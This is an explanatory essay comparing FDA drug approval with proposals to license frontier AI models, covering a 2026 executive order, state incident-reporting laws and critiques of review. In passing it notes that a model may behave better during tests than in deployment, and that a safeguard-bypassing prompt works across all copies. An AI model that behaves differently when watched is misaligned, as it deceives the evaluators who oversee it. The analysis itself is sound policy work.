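After release, data accumulate much faster for language models than for drugs. By 2009, fewer than 40,000 people in the United States had received natalizumab. If each of OpenAI's users has one conversation a week, together they have three million about every 25 minutes. The company could notice a rare harm quickly if it were visible in the conversation. Often it would not be, because people act later and elsewhere on what they have read.

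### Proposals for a license

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have themselves asked for licensing. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing requirements that included risk assessments before release. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also wants an approval system like the FDA's.

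*Certified Safe* (2024) describes in detail how such a system could work. It would apply only to models whose training uses more than a set amount of computation:

| Stage | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Submits a timeline, estimates of how the model's abilities will grow, and security measures | Authorizes the training |
| During training | Plans experiments to meet each requirement | Monitors the training and lists the requirements for release |
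| After training | Runs the experiments | Verifies the results and checks them against the list |
| After release | Maintains the safety and security measures | Enforces the conditions of release and can order a recall |

*Certified Safe* uses the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types as its main example and drug approval as a second. Under its proposal, control begins before training because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could use it internally without ever releasing it. The paper acknowledges that it would be hard to write a complete list of requirements and to find experiments that show whether each one is met.

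The AI Now Institute, a research organization that brought together experts on the FDA and on AI, called "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and suggested borrowing particular tools from the agency. In its view, the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, because a regulator can test whether a product works for a stated purpose. Financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for the general models underlying those applications, because nobody can list all their possible harms in advance.

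The institute also pointed out that AI policy concentrates on safety and rarely asks for proof of benefit. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, but a regulator that knows only how often a model causes harm could not do the same for the model.

The institute also argues that a regulator has the most power before a product is on sale, when the company needs its permission. The FDA can still order changes or seek a recall afterward, but the institute thinks the agency's record at that stage is much weaker.

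### The White House and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. In early May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying a process to release such models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

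President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). Even the draft order did not make review mandatory (Just Security, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026).

The order that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has little in common with drug approval. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also directs them to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing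 in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order does not require any test of harm to a model's users.

The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Just Security reports that the clause against licensing was also new, but BGR does not list it among the notable changes.

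Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a related model, Fable. Londoño (2026) explains in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut both models down. Fable returned some weeks later with new restrictions. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly only after the government approved the release in July.

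*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "a licensing system in disguise". Two episodes show that the government can hold back a model, but not that it reviews every model or applies a consistent standard.

Outsiders cannot check the standard. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only selected companies would see the details, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. The FDA, by contrast, publishes the reviews behind its drug approvals, so a doctor who doubts a decision can look up how many patients were in the trial and how many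 were harmed.

### Delay, political misuse and large companies

Critics of drug-style approval object that delay also kills people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when an approved drug harms someone, but rarely when patients die waiting for one, so they have a reason to be too cautious. A slow review of a general-purpose model could delay progress in many fields at once.

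The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months a typical AI model stays current. This overstates the time regulators take, because the drug figure runs from discovery to registration. *Certified Safe* puts the FDA's own review at 6 to 10 months, though even that could take most of the time a model stays current.

Releasing products without a review can be deadly too. In 1937, a company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The delay worth accepting for a model depends on its benefits and dangers, and a developer's own tests may not be enough to determine either.

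Critics also fear political misuse. Londoño warns that officials could punish companies they dislike, especially since AI models produce speech. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a competitor of a company he has invested in. It accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that nobody can tell while the process is secret.

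In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked officials at the federal center for AI standards to report informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department.

These examples are a stronger argument against informal control than against licensing by law. Londoño considers the FDA's process deeply flawed, but he thinks regulators under an approval system set up by Congress would at least have to give technical reasons for their decisions and let companies challenge them. He and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to set the rules, although he prefers a much lighter system.

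A third objection is that approval favors large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, similarly argues that the White House framework favors incumbents because the government left most open-source developers out of the preview. A threshold based on computation, as in *Certified Safe*, would exempt most small developers at first, but it would become less useful as developers learn to get better performance from less computation. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

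Some proposals try to avoid these problems with a different kind of regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) expects the industry and the administration to settle on a body like FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Just Security would make review mandatory only for hacking ability, which is easier to test than most other dangers because a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't. It argues that a voluntary system cannot restrain a developer that is reckless or stops cooperating.

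### How AI deployments differ from patients

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined what makes approval work for drugs and whether frontier AI meets the same conditions. They first note that a drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model, however, can change after its developer has tested it. Other companies may train it further, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards, so a test of the original may not apply to the altered version.

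The kinds of harm from frontier AI are also harder to predict than those from drugs. Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure this. With frontier AI, people may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone assign probabilities to them. Developers often use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, but testers can only try what they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a model may learn to behave better during tests than in use.

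Drugs can also cause unexpected harm, as natalizumab did, but they act on the human body, so doctors know where to look for it. A general-purpose model can cause harm through anything people use it for.

Most drugs harm only those who take them, whereas a hacker with a capable model can harm people who have never used it. Unlike patients, the victims of a cyberattack cannot refuse the risk, and they receive none of the model's benefits. The AI Now Institute makes a related distinction between a system's users and its subjects, such as job applicants whose employer uses AI to screen them. A regulator that counted harm only among users would miss the harm to both cyberattack victims and subjects.

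Carpenter and Ezell point out that these risks also cross borders and can arise before release. Someone may still steal a dangerous model after a company abandons it, whereas an abandoned drug usually harms no one.

Copies of a model also tend to fail together. One patient's bad reaction does not usually mean that the next patient will have one, because patients' bodies differ. But copies of a model share the same parameters, so a prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards will probably work on the others. A rate of one harmful conversation in a million could mean 1,200 unrelated failures a week. It could also mean that the model is safe for months until someone publishes such a prompt, and then causes tens of thousands of failures within days. A bound computed from independent conversations does not distinguish between these cases.

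Some users also deliberately try to make a model misbehave, whereas patients don't try to bring on a drug's side effects. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts before and after release, and that it may weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase requests to avoid detection. A model that gives one harmful reply per million ordinary prompts could still reply harmfully to almost every prompt from a skilled attacker, as long as such attackers are rare in the test data.

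Frequent new versions add to the problem because the permitted errors add up, as they do with monthly updates to an insulin policy. If a developer used δ = 0.1 for each of four releases in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year could be as high as 40%. Doctors can keep learning about a drug's risks for decades because its molecule stays the same, but what developers learn about one model may not hold for its successor.

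Carpenter and Ezell consider the difficulty of enforcing tests and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk the main obstacles to approval, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. They note that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. It began with a 1906 US law that let the government act against drugs only after they were on sale. Better tests and lighter forms of regulation might help make approval of AI possible too, although Carpenter and Ezell warn that a severe enough disaster could happen first.

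### Reporting incidents after release

For now, US states mainly require developers to be open about safety. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), describes the duties in the first two states:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
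|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required |

New York's duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. For a company at that revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The AI Now Institute argues that penalties for AI companies would have to go far beyond the current standard to affect the largest ones.

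In the example with 1,200 harmful conversations a week, about 500 more would occur within 72 hours and about 2,600 within 15 days. The shorter deadline could therefore reduce harm, but only if someone fixes the problem once it is reported.

New York's law covers "critical safety incidents", so developers don't have to report every conversation that may have hurt someone. Drug regulators collect reports about individual patients, which can reveal a pattern that no single doctor would notice. A language model could slightly worsen the mental health of many users without causing any single event serious enough to report.

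Incident reports alone also don't show how common a harm is. The FDA could calculate a rate for natalizumab because it had a count of patients. AI developers know how many conversations their users have, but a state that receives only incident reports cannot calculate a rate, and neither can outside researchers if the reports are confidential. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could at least exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. How much the reports reveal will also depend on how states apply their laws, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to influence AI regulation elsewhere.

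The FDA can also order new studies after approval, but companies often fail to finish them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study those drugs further.
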